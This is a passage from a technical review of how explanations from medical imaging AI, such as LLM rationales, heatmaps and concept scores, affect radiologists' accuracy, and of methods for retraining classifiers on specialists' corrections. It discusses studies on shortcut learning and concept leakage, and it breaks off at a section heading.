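Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, but this figure, which the abstract gives first, includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. They were 7.2 points more accurate than radiologists who saw only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), which is a better measure of what the reasoning added. Radiologists who saw the list of five were hardly more accurate than those without help.

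The explanation accounts for only part of the 7.2 points. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 80% of cases when asked to reason step by step and in 75% when simply asked for a diagnosis, so the group shown its reasoning also got more accurate advice. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for the reasoning. They found no significant effect when they looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, but that comparison used fewer cases and could have missed a real effect.

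Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mainly by leading radiologists to accept GPT-4's right answers, which they did in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw only a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. When GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases with the list, 30% with the reasoning and 25% to 31% with the plain diagnosis.

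They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it did not (91%). If they had been checking the steps, errors would probably have made them at least slightly less likely to accept the diagnosis. These percentages come from few patients, since GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four cases.

One case suggests why the list did badly. A 59-year-old woman had pain in an eye that had been blind for years, a mass in that eye and many tumours in her liver. The step-by-step answer correctly identified melanoma of the eye. The list offered metastatic carcinoma and four other diagnoses, none of them melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The written description of this patient mentioned the mass and the tumours, so GPT-4's reasoning required little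 or no interpretation of the images.

Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul used a stronger model in a later experiment, published in August 2026. *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases, including X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. They received help either from GPT-5, which was right in 76% of cases, or from GPT-4o, which was right in 27%. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions, while GPT-4o worked from the images. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a current model would explain an image that it had to read itself.

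Song and colleagues scored the quality of the written rationales and found that better ones lowered the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds that a reader would accept a wrong one by 71%. Greater expertise lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and supported this with an accurate-sounding description of the mass that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion. In another case, the model correctly diagnosed mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, from a characteristic ring on the CT scan. Its rationale scored 5 out of 5. Three of the five readers were wrong at first, but all five gave the correct diagnosis after reading the rationale.

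This experiment and the one with ChestAId, both published in *Radiology*, point to the same risk with quite different explanations. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) compared labels alone with full written reasoning from a newer kind of model, but had only two readers. No large experiment has yet given specialists a current model that reads the images itself and varied only the explanation.

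### A rise from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, published in February 2026, reports the most impressive result for heatmaps. Three radiologists checked 912 lung CT images for cancer, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%. The paper attributes both improvements to the heatmaps.

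The design can't support this, because the radiologists always read the images without heatmaps first. On the second reading they had already seen every image, and might have remembered some or noticed something they had missed. They would probably also have been faster. The paper describes no control group that read the images twice without heatmaps. With such a group, the effect of the heatmaps would be

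$$(\text{second}-\text{first})_{\text{heatmap group}}-(\text{second}-\text{first})_{\text{control group}}.$$

If the control group had improved from 96.7% to 98.7%, for example, repetition would account for 2 of the 3.2 points and the heatmaps for at most 1.2.

Even this would not isolate the effect of the explanation, because a heatmap that highlights a tumour also reveals the model's classification to the radiologist. The final model classified 905 of the 912 test images correctly, so a radiologist who ignored the explanations and copied its labels would have scored 99.2%. To separate the two effects, the control group would have to see the model's label without the heatmap on the second reading.

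The number of images also makes the result look more certain than it is. The 912 test images came from only 24 patients, an average of 38 each, and neighbouring slices of one patient's lung look very similar. An improvement of 3.2 points is about 29 images, which a radiologist could gain by changing her mind about a single patient.

In a crossover design, half the readers start with the aid and half without it, and they swap after a break, so that familiarity from repetition helps both conditions equally. *PancDS in Real‐World Practice* describes a crossover study where nine radiologists read 110 pancreatic CT cases, half of them cancers and half inflammatory masses. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, Lemke and colleagues used a crossover design for chest X-rays in 2026 and found that AI made reading faster but no more accurate. Both studies tested AI assistance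 as a whole, so neither can show what an explanation adds to a label.

### What a specialist's approval predicts

After the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, participants ranked the four displays. Text had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text and heatmaps combined (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heatmaps alone (3.11). Participants also thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were the same model. Yet text alone, the display they preferred, led to the most errors when the label was wrong.

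Ratings of individual explanations were more informative. Participants rated explanations as more useful in cases that they then judged correctly, so perceived and actual usefulness were somewhat related. But they also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the label, whether or not it was right, so high ratings may partly reflect agreement with the label.

When participants correctly rejected a label, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, presumably because an obviously wrong heatmap had exposed the error. A developer who sees a usefulness rating of 6 out of 7 therefore can't tell whether the heatmap marked the disease or was so wrong that it revealed the model's mistake. Asking doctors separately whether the explanation is correct and whether it changed their minds would distinguish the two cases.

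In the ChestAId experiment, physicians found boxes and example films about equally useful, even though boxes led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was correct. Spitzer and colleagues likewise found similar ratings for formats that led to quite different results. Experts' ratings were more informative, however. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice from ChestAId 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while other physicians rated it 0.39 points more useful.

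Approval thus predicts fairly well that a doctor will follow the advice, and whether this helps depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose that a doctor has to accept or reject a suggested finding. If an explanation raises her acceptance of right suggestions by $r$ points and of wrong ones by $w$ points, and a share $a$ of suggestions is right, her accuracy changes by

$$ar-(1-a)w.$$

In a hypothetical case where readers accept 80% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, the odds reported by AuntMinnie imply that a better rationale would raise these figures to about 83.5% and 53.3%. Then $r$ is 3.5 and $w$ is 13.3, so the better rationale improves accuracy only if the model is right more than 79% of the time. GPT-5's 76% would fall just short, and GPT-4o's 27% would be far below. Other starting figures would move the threshold, but a persuasive explanation is clearly riskier with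 a weak model.

Specialists' approval of an explanation is most likely to predict harm when the label is wrong but the explanation describes something that is really on the scan. The description of the chest wall mass convinced four of five readers, and checking it against the scan would not have exposed the wrong diagnosis. To catch the error, a radiologist would have had to ask what else could cause the same appearance. Radiologists are better protected when a wrong label comes with a visibly bad explanation, but developers cannot count on that happening.

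These experiments are also short, and doctors' habits may change over months of use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that detects pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or started checking it less carefully. The study did not test explanations, but it suggests that a specialist who objects to a wrong label in her first month with a system may accept the same label a year later.

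## Retraining a model on the regions a specialist marks

A doctor who recognizes a bad explanation may still diagnose that patient correctly, but the classifier doesn't change and can make the same mistake on the next image. In explanation-guided training, the developer tries to change the classifier by retraining it on specialists' corrections as well as on the correct labels. Most of this research uses corrected heatmaps, on which someone has marked the region that matters or the region the classifier should ignore.

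### From an outline to a penalty

In the constructed case, the radiologist might outline both lungs and say that nothing outside them can show pneumonia. Software scales her outline to the size of the network's input and stores it as a mask, a grid with a 1 for every pixel outside the outline and a 0 for every pixel inside it. The film goes into the training set with its label and its mask. Whenever the training procedure reaches this film, it computes an explanation of the network's current output and measures how much of that explanation falls on pixels marked 1. It then adds this amount as a penalty to the error it is trying to reduce.

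Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the version that most later work cites. Their explanation is the input gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. For a single image, the quantity to minimise is

$$L=-\log p+\lambda\sum_{d}\left(A_d\,g_d\right)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, $A_d$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is forbidden and 0 if not, $g_d$ is the gradient at that pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. (Ross and colleagues take the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all classes, which made training slightly more stable, and add the usual term that keeps the network's weights small.)

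Suppose that an image has only four pixels, with gradients 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and that the last two are forbidden. The penalty is

$$0.8^2+0.2^2=0.64+0.04=0.68.$$

The first two pixels add nothing to the penalty, however large their gradients. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.91, the label loss is 0.094, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the total is 0.094 + 0.068 = 0.162. Suppose a small change to the weights would lower the third gradient from 0.8 to 0.2 but also lower the probability of the correct label to 0.88. The label loss would rise to 0.128 and the weighted penalty would fall to 0.008, for a total of 0.136. Training therefore favours the change, although the network would fit the label slightly less well. With $\lambda=0$, the original weights would have the lower loss.

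The formula discourages the use of forbidden pixels but does not reward the use of permitted ones, because nobody knows in advance how large their gradients should be. When a network assigns a label a very high probability, small changes to even the most relevant pixels may hardly affect the output.

Developers normally choose settings like $\lambda$ by checking accuracy on films held back from training. This works poorly for $\lambda$ because these films usually contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the label loss and the penalty are about equally large. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a much larger $\lambda$ the network did no better than guessing.

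One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network trained normally scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the network was trained not to rely on the squares, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as it achieves on digits without squares.

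A second test, on tiny coloured images, suggests how many corrections a developer might need. Either of two rules gave the right label, and the network always learned the same one. To make it learn the other, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the training set. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some marked images. That is encouraging, since a radiologist could mark 50 films in an afternoon. But the forbidden pixels in these images were always the four corners, whereas lungs and stray letters vary in size and position from film to film.

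Ross and colleagues also describe a method for cases in which nobody knows what to forbid. The developer trains a series of networks, penalising each for using the pixels that most influenced the earlier ones, and an expert chooses the network with the most sensible explanations. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already avoided the squares.

Many medical studies apply the penalty to a Grad-CAM heatmap instead of to single pixels. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) keep only the cells with at least half the maximum heat and penalise the share of their heat that lies outside the radiologist's box. If these cells hold 10 units of heat and 4 of those units are inside the box, the penalty is 0.6. The network can lower the penalty by moving heat into any part of the box. The heat does not have to fill the box, because a rectangle around a lesion also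 contains healthy tissue. When a film shows several diseases, the method makes a separate heatmap for each, so heat for fluid around the lung does not count as correct if it falls in the box around an enlarged heart.

### Altered copies of the film

A developer can also change the training images instead of the loss. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) does this with an algorithm called CAIPI, which picks an unlabeled image, usually one the classifier is uncertain about, and shows the user the predicted label and an explanation. If both are right, the user does nothing. If the label is wrong, she corrects only the label. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts of the image that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.

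For each part of an image the specialist marks, CAIPI makes several copies of the image that differ only in that part and keep the same label. It then adds the copies to the training set and retrains the classifier. The radiologist in the constructed case accepted the label but rejected the heatmap, so she would mark the patch containing the letter R. With three copies per marked part, the training set would gain three films labelled pneumonia, with the letter replaced by, for example, random noise. The letter would then predict pneumonia less well, so the network would benefit less from using it.

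CAIPI can also replace the marked region with the same region from another training image of the same class. That would work poorly here, because if most pneumonia films carry an R, the replacement will often contain one too. Copying an image also copies any mistake in its label. The CT scan later showed that the man did not have pneumonia, so all three copies would have trained the network on the wrong label.

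CAIPI works with any classifier and any explanation that divides the image into parts, whereas the penalty needs a network whose gradients the developer can compute. But CAIPI requires somebody to decide how to alter each kind of image sensibly, and Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty partly for this reason. The developer also has to keep the original training images and pay for more computing.

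A more drastic option is to train on the marked region alone. Software keeps the pixels inside the outline and greys out or shuffles the rest. The network cannot learn to use the letter R if no training image contains it. But in use the network will receive whole films, which look different from the masked ones. An outline that is too tight also removes real evidence, such as fluid at the other lung base when the radiologist outlines only the haze.

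### Experiments on medical images

*Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (Kadir, Nunnari and Sonntag, 2023) describes a system in which a dermatologist can correct both the label and the heatmap. The software turns the heatmap into a black-and-white picture, so the dermatologist only has to switch pixels on or off. Retraining uses a weighted sum of the label loss and a loss based on the IoU between the heatmap and the correction. Unlike CAIPI, the method needs only the new images and the feedback, which helps a hospital that bought its classifier without the training data.

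The researchers simulated the feedback with stored masks from a public collection, so no dermatologist corrected anything during the experiment, despite the paper's title. The masks mark five features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules. The images showed ordinary moles, melanomas and benign keratoses (harmless scaly growths). The researchers retrained the network on the labels alone, the masks alone or both.

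| Retrained on | IoU with masks | Accuracy | Melanomas identified | Ordinary moles identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.106 | 74% | 74% | 75% |
| Labels and masks | 0.127 | 64% | 78% | 59% |
| Masks | 0.18 | 76% | 49% | 85% |

Kadir and colleagues conclude that adding the masks improved the explanations and preserved classification performance. They judge performance by the average of the three classes' detection rates, which stayed at 70%. Overall accuracy, however, fell by ten percentage points because the network misclassified many more ordinary moles. A clinic might accept the lower accuracy in return for finding more melanomas, but it would mean more unnecessary biopsies. IoU also rose only slightly, and at 0.127 the heatmap and the mask still barely overlap. In a second experiment, which added the corrections in 20 small batches, accuracy with labels and masks hardly changed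 (77% after the first batch and 76% after the last) and IoU rose from 0.12 to 0.14.

Drawing masks takes time, so Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023), in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, reduced the feedback to two heatmaps, one good and one bad. Their collection of chest X-rays had the same fault as the one in the Frankfurt project, in that all the viral pneumonia films came from young children, and their classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the shoulder joints. The good example concentrated on the chest and the bad one did not. For every training film, the method multiplies the film by its heatmap and measures the distance $d$ from the result to each example. The penalty is

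$$\max\left(0,\ d_{\text{good}}-d_{\text{bad}}+1\right),$$

which is zero once the film is closer to the good example than to the bad one by at least 1.

The researchers picked the two heatmaps themselves. They trained on 3,200 films in four classes and used stored lung masks from radiologists only to measure the result. The share of the hottest 5% of pixels that fell inside the lungs rose from 32% to 35%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%.

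Hagos and colleagues suggest that the first classifier may have scored well by using the children's bones, or that the two examples may have been badly chosen. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because the test films came from the same collection. Recognising children therefore helped on the test too, and a classifier that stopped doing so would probably lose accuracy. Testing both classifiers on a few hundred films of adults with viral pneumonia would have shown whether the retrained one was better despite its lower score. As a side effect, the method also pulls every heatmap towards one patient's film, although pneumonia may be in the left lung of one patient and the right lung of another.

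In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023), a program chose the two examples by comparing heatmaps with the stored masks, so no person judged the heatmaps in this version. The share of the masked region that the heatmaps covered rose from 0.685 to 0.705, but accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The classifier got worse on Covid-19 and viral pneumonia and slightly better on normal films.

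The larger experiments by Faruqui and Dubey used 15,000 chest X-rays from the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR. Radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality before the classifiers existed, so here too nobody corrected a classifier's own heatmap. The October 2026 study trained four networks with and without the penalty. The F1 score in the table, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of real findings that the network reports.

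| Network | Heat inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14% → 63% | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5% → 55% | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6% → 40% | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 10% → 57% | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The diagnoses hardly changed, even though the heatmaps changed a great deal. Even the weakest penalty, a tenth of the strongest, produced most of the change in the heatmaps. Faruqui and Dubey trained each network only once per setting, so differences of one or two hundredths in the F1 score may be due to chance. They also used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the improvement, and they acknowledge that better agreement with the boxes does not establish that the heatmaps are faithful. A network might have learned to produce Grad-CAM maps that match the boxes while still using the same evidence. The test films came from the same collection as the training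 films, so the study also cannot show whether the networks would perform better at another hospital.

Their earlier study, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), trained 224 classifiers on seven findings from the same collection. As the penalty grew stronger, median accuracy stayed about the same, but average accuracy fell slightly and results varied more, so the penalty seems to have harmed a minority of classifiers. Stronger penalties also concentrated the heat in fewer of the boxes. A radiologist using such a map to look for disease would see less stray heat, but more lesions with no heat on them.

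Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, report a better result. They trained on X-rays from 3,025 patients with stored expert boxes and tested on 553 others. Their classifier detected 69.7% of cases of atelectasis, compared with 64.9% and 63.8% for two existing methods. But their training also used a component that needs no boxes and pushes the network to use different regions for different diseases. When they removed components one at a time, they found that this one had a strong effect, so the boxes don't explain all of the improvement.

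Real physicians took part in *MEDebiaser* (2025), where they adjusted a classifier over several rounds and watched its heatmaps and performance charts change. One said, "After two rounds of adjustments, I could see the results getting better". Physicians and engineers generally agreed that the system helped them work together. This is useful evidence that doctors are able and willing to give such feedback. Their impressions are weaker evidence that the classifier improved, because a heatmap that moves to the right place looks like progress even if the diagnoses do not improve.

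Two other projects try to save specialists' time. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) uses eye movements recorded from five radiologists as they read about 3,000 chest X-rays. Software places a blurred spot wherever a radiologist's gaze rested for at least 150 milliseconds, and makes the spot stronger the longer the gaze lasted. The radiologists don't have to draw anything, but they presumably also look for a long time at places that turn out to be healthy. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) selects which images to use for training, giving priority to those on which the classifier is uncertain or its heatmap differs from the region the radiologist marked.

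### Better heatmaps without better accuracy

Researchers correct a classifier's heatmaps mainly in the hope that it will then work on films without the shortcut. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019, presented at a conference in 2021). They expected heatmaps and accuracy to improve together.

In the first experiment, the classifier had to recognise an enlarged heart on films from a Spanish collection and an American one. The Spanish collection supplied 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts in the training set but only 10% in the test set, so a classifier that had learned to recognise Spanish films would do badly on the test. The permitted region was a circle that left out the edges of the film. In the second experiment, the classifier had to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was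 whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back or from back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia films had one beam direction, and the proportions were reversed in the test. The permitted regions were stored boxes around the pneumonia. No specialist gave feedback on the classifiers in either experiment.

The researchers compared ordinary training with several ways of using the regions. Besides the penalty by Ross and colleagues, they tried a related penalty called GradMask, training on the region alone, and ActDiff, which shows the network each film twice, once whole and once with everything outside the region shuffled, and penalises any difference between the internal features. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because the link between the shortcut and the label is reversed in the test films.

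| Training | Enlarged heart: AUROC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Region alone | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Using the regions often helped. In the pneumonia experiment, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its heatmaps overlapped with the boxes slightly less than those of the ordinary classifier. GradMask produced the best heatmaps in that experiment, but its classifier did no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, training on the region alone gave the highest AUROC, though with large variation between runs, and the heatmaps highlighted the shoulder even more than before. A developer who chose among these classifiers by looking at heatmaps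 would have picked the wrong one in both experiments.

The same group also ran a test on artificial images of crosses, with a small box in one corner as the shortcut. In that test, better heatmaps came with better accuracy. So the usual expectation holds when the shortcut is a separate object in a separate place, as in the digits with grey squares, but it failed on the two sets of real films.

Correcting for a shortcut that isn't there can make a model worse. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between pneumonia and beam direction, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.76, but ActDiff reached only 0.60 and training on the region alone only 0.50. The two gradient penalties did almost no damage, at 0.75 each. A developer should therefore have some evidence of a shortcut before using the stronger methods.

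These experiments were small, with a few thousand training films each, and the shift between training and test was extreme. The researchers caution against concluding that heatmaps and accuracy are never related. However, one condition favored the methods: the researchers tuned each one on films in which the shortcut was already reversed. A hospital that had such films could add them to the training set instead.

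Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in November, separated penalties on explanations from changes to the training images more clearly. They pasted pictures of clothing, such as shirts and shoes, onto unrelated photographs, and the network had to name the garment. They then added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that went with the garment, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. Because they had assembled the pictures themselves, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment and didn't need a human to mark them.

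Penalties on explanations raised the share of heat on the garment, which is their direct aim, by up to 14 percentage points on average. When the researchers assigned the shortcut at random in the test images, however, these penalties improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training with additional images that showed only the garment raised the share of heat on it less, but improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

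The researchers also tested what the networks relied on by showing them either the garment alone or the shortcut alone. Networks trained with garment-only images usually got better at recognising the bare garment and worse at guessing from the bare shortcut, especially when the shortcut was a corner square or a strongly linked background. The penalties produced smaller and less consistent changes. This is fairly direct evidence that a penalty can improve how an explanation looks without much changing what the network relies on. Dembinsky and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

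The 4.8 points may overstate what the method would achieve in radiology, because cutting out the relevant region is easier and safer for clothing than for chest X-rays. A shirt has a sharp outline, and nothing outside it helps to identify it, whereas a haze in the lung fades into its surroundings and a radiologist may also use the heart and ribs to interpret it. The weak effect of the penalties is less likely to be peculiar to clothing, because the heatmaps and F1 scores from VinDr-CXR show a similar gap.

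### Shortcuts without an outline

In the clothing experiment, garment-only images helped least against the colour tint. The tint covers the garment as well as the background, so it is still there after the background has gone. The four-pixel image shows why a penalty has the same difficulty. Suppose that one hospital's machine makes every pixel brighter by an amount $b$, and that the network has a gradient of 0.25 at each pixel. Its output for films from that hospital rises by

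$$0.25b+0.25b+0.25b+0.25b=b.$$

If the developer forbids the last two pixels, the network can change its gradients to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The penalty is then zero, but the output still rises by $0.5b+0.5b=b$, so the network identifies the hospital as well as before. Its heatmap now lies entirely inside the permitted region. However, a letter R on the third pixel would no longer affect the output.

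Shortcuts of this kind are common in medicine. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) contrasts local shortcuts, such as a hospital's marks on a chest X-ray, with global ones, such as the patient's position, the type of machine and the size of the image. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) explains that hospitals use different scanners and settings, and that a cancer hospital has more patients with cancer than a community hospital, so a network can improve its guesses by recognising the hospital from the look of its images. The beam direction in Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia experiment also affects the whole film, including the lungs.

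*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looked for where in the image shortcuts occur when classifiers detect fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays from a large Stanford collection. Signs of shortcut use were spread over many parts of the X-ray. This is only suggestive, because the fluid's position varies, which could blur the result.

A small shortcut can also lie inside the permitted region, as a chest tube does when a radiologist outlines a pneumothorax. A tighter outline may not help, because the heatmap is often too coarse to match it. Faruqui and Dubey found that their penalty worked worst for findings much smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid.

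For such shortcuts, the specialist's words are probably more useful than her drawing. If she says that the films from one hospital look overexposed, the developer can add copies with randomly altered exposure, which applies CAIPI's idea to a property of the whole film. Where no simple alteration exists, as with the patient's age, the developer needs other films. In the enlarged-heart experiment, ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.93 when patients with and without the disease came equally from both collections. The best region method reached 0.77 with the unbalanced collections. The two figures come from different test sets, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a developer who can balance the data should do that first.

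## Correcting the concepts and example images a model uses

An outline cannot exclude every shortcut, but some models allow other corrections. A specialist can change the score of a named finding in a concept model, or reject an image patch that a prototype model compares new films with.

### Changing one finding

In the simplest concept model, the second stage multiplies each finding's score by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that a model estimates the probability $p$ of heart failure from two findings, pleural effusion ($e$) and an enlarged heart ($h$), each scored from 0 to 1:

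$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-3.5+2.5\,e+2.5\,h.$$

The left side is called the log-odds, and a value of 0 means a probability of 50%. For one patient, the first stage scores the effusion at 0.2 and the enlarged heart at 0.8. The log-odds are −3.5 + 0.5 + 2.0 = −1, which is a probability of 27%. The radiologist sees an obvious effusion on the film and raises its score from 0.2 to 1.0. This adds 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 to the log-odds, raising them to +1 and the probability to 73%, so she can see how much the effusion score affects the prediction.

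The radiologist's edit applies only to this patient. The network that scored the effusion at 0.2 is unchanged and will probably underrate a similar effusion in another patient. To prevent that, the developer has to add the film and the corrected finding to the training set and retrain the first stage. She may also object to the second stage, for instance because a weight of 2.5 is too high for a finding with many causes. Lowering the weight would change the result for every patient with some effusion.

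### Knee X-rays with known findings

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested such edits on knee X-rays. Their models graded osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 using ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Before any edits, the models' typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, about the same as an ordinary network's.

The researchers then replaced predicted findings with the values recorded in the dataset. Replacing two lowered the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part in the experiment, although the recorded values came mostly from a single radiologist's readings. Koh and colleagues say that only careful human studies could show whether a radiologist and a model together do better than either alone.

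Knees are also a favourable case because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so correct findings nearly determine it. On a chest X-ray, by contrast, consolidation may indicate pneumonia or bleeding into the lung.

How the developer trains the model affects what an edit does. A model whose second stage learned from true findings was slightly less accurate than the others without edits, but the most accurate once all ten findings were replaced. A model that learned both stages together, with little emphasis on getting the findings right, became slightly worse when corrected. Edits also helped less when the second stage was a simple weighted sum, as in the effusion example, than when it was a small network, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer therefore has to test edits directly, since good accuracy on labels and findings does not guarantee that corrections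 will help.

### Findings and links chosen by a radiologist

For chest X-rays, radiologists have mostly contributed before training, by choosing the findings a model uses as concepts. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) describes XpertXAI, a concept model with 17 findings and six labels. A consultant radiologist took about 20 minutes to list the findings. Software then searched the written reports for phrases that express them, so nobody had to mark the 35,893 X-rays by hand.

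One radiologist scored XpertXAI's explanations for 60 films, 40 of them with lung cancer. All the explanations for healthy films and most of those for cancers got the top score for clinical relevance. The radiologist's only criticism was that the model sometimes confused masses with nodules.

An edit could fix that mistake for a single patient, but Rafferty and colleagues did not test edits. The best version of XpertXAI computes the label with a decision tree, which checks whether scores exceed set thresholds. Editing a score might therefore change the label only if the score crosses a threshold, such as by rising from 0.49 to 0.51 when the threshold is 0.5. XpertXAI also displays the two findings with the highest scores, whether or not the tree used them, so a radiologist could correct a displayed finding without affecting the label.

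The same group's 2026 model, in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, displays the findings that contributed most to the label. It reasons from diseases to the findings they cause. The single radiologist who chose its 11 findings also marked the link between each finding and each of the six labels as strong, weak or absent. If $\eta_{jk}$ is the strength of the link between disease $j$ and finding $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason, then

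$$P(\text{finding }k\mid\text{diseases present})=1-(1-\lambda_k)\prod_{j\ \text{present}}(1-\eta_{jk}).$$

The radiologist's table links consolidation only to pneumonia. Suppose this link has a strength of 0.7 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Consolidation then appears in 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without. If the probability of pneumonia was 10% beforehand, confirming consolidation raises it to 61%, and ruling consolidation out lowers it to 3%.

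The radiologist's table of links works like a correction given in advance for every patient. When the researchers let the same model learn its links freely, it linked pneumothorax to the finding "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46, although a film that shows air outside the lung is abnormal. The average AUROC was 0.797 with the table and 0.763 without it.

The researchers judged the explanations by comparing them with findings that software had extracted from the reports. They have not tested edits, and they have not yet run a formal radiologist evaluation of explanation quality, which they call an important next step. A radiologist might learn little from some edits. Two of the 11 findings, "infection" and "pneumonitis" (inflammation of the lung), are close to being diagnoses of pneumonia, so raising "infection" from 0.2 to 1.0 is nearly the same as changing the label by hand.

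### Leakage

Editing a concept score has the intended effect only if the score measures the concept it is named after. Researchers call it leakage when a score carries information beyond that concept.

Suppose two films both show consolidation, one from pneumonia and the other from bleeding. If the two stages are trained together, the first may learn to give the pneumonia film a consolidation score of 0.95 and the other film 0.65. The second stage may learn to compute the log-odds of pneumonia as $20(c-0.8)$, where $c$ is the consolidation score. The probabilities of pneumonia are then 95% and 5%, so the model classifies both films correctly. But if the radiologist sees definite consolidation on the second film and correctly raises its score to 1.0, its probability of pneumonia rises to 98%, because the model distinguished the two films only by their consolidation scores.

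The erased information could equally have been a shortcut, such as the letter R, and the radiologist cannot tell from the score which she is removing.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true findings. If the true findings allow 80% and the model reaches 86%, the extra six points must come from something else. The measure can miss leakage in a model that makes enough other errors to stay below 80%.

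Some researchers try to remove leakage, while *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it. The defence has some merit because 11 findings cannot describe everything useful on a chest X-ray, and a model limited to them may diagnose less well. But in a model with leakage, a radiologist can enter a correct finding and get a worse label. A developer who wants specialists to edit findings should probably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid this.

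### Correcting only some of the errors

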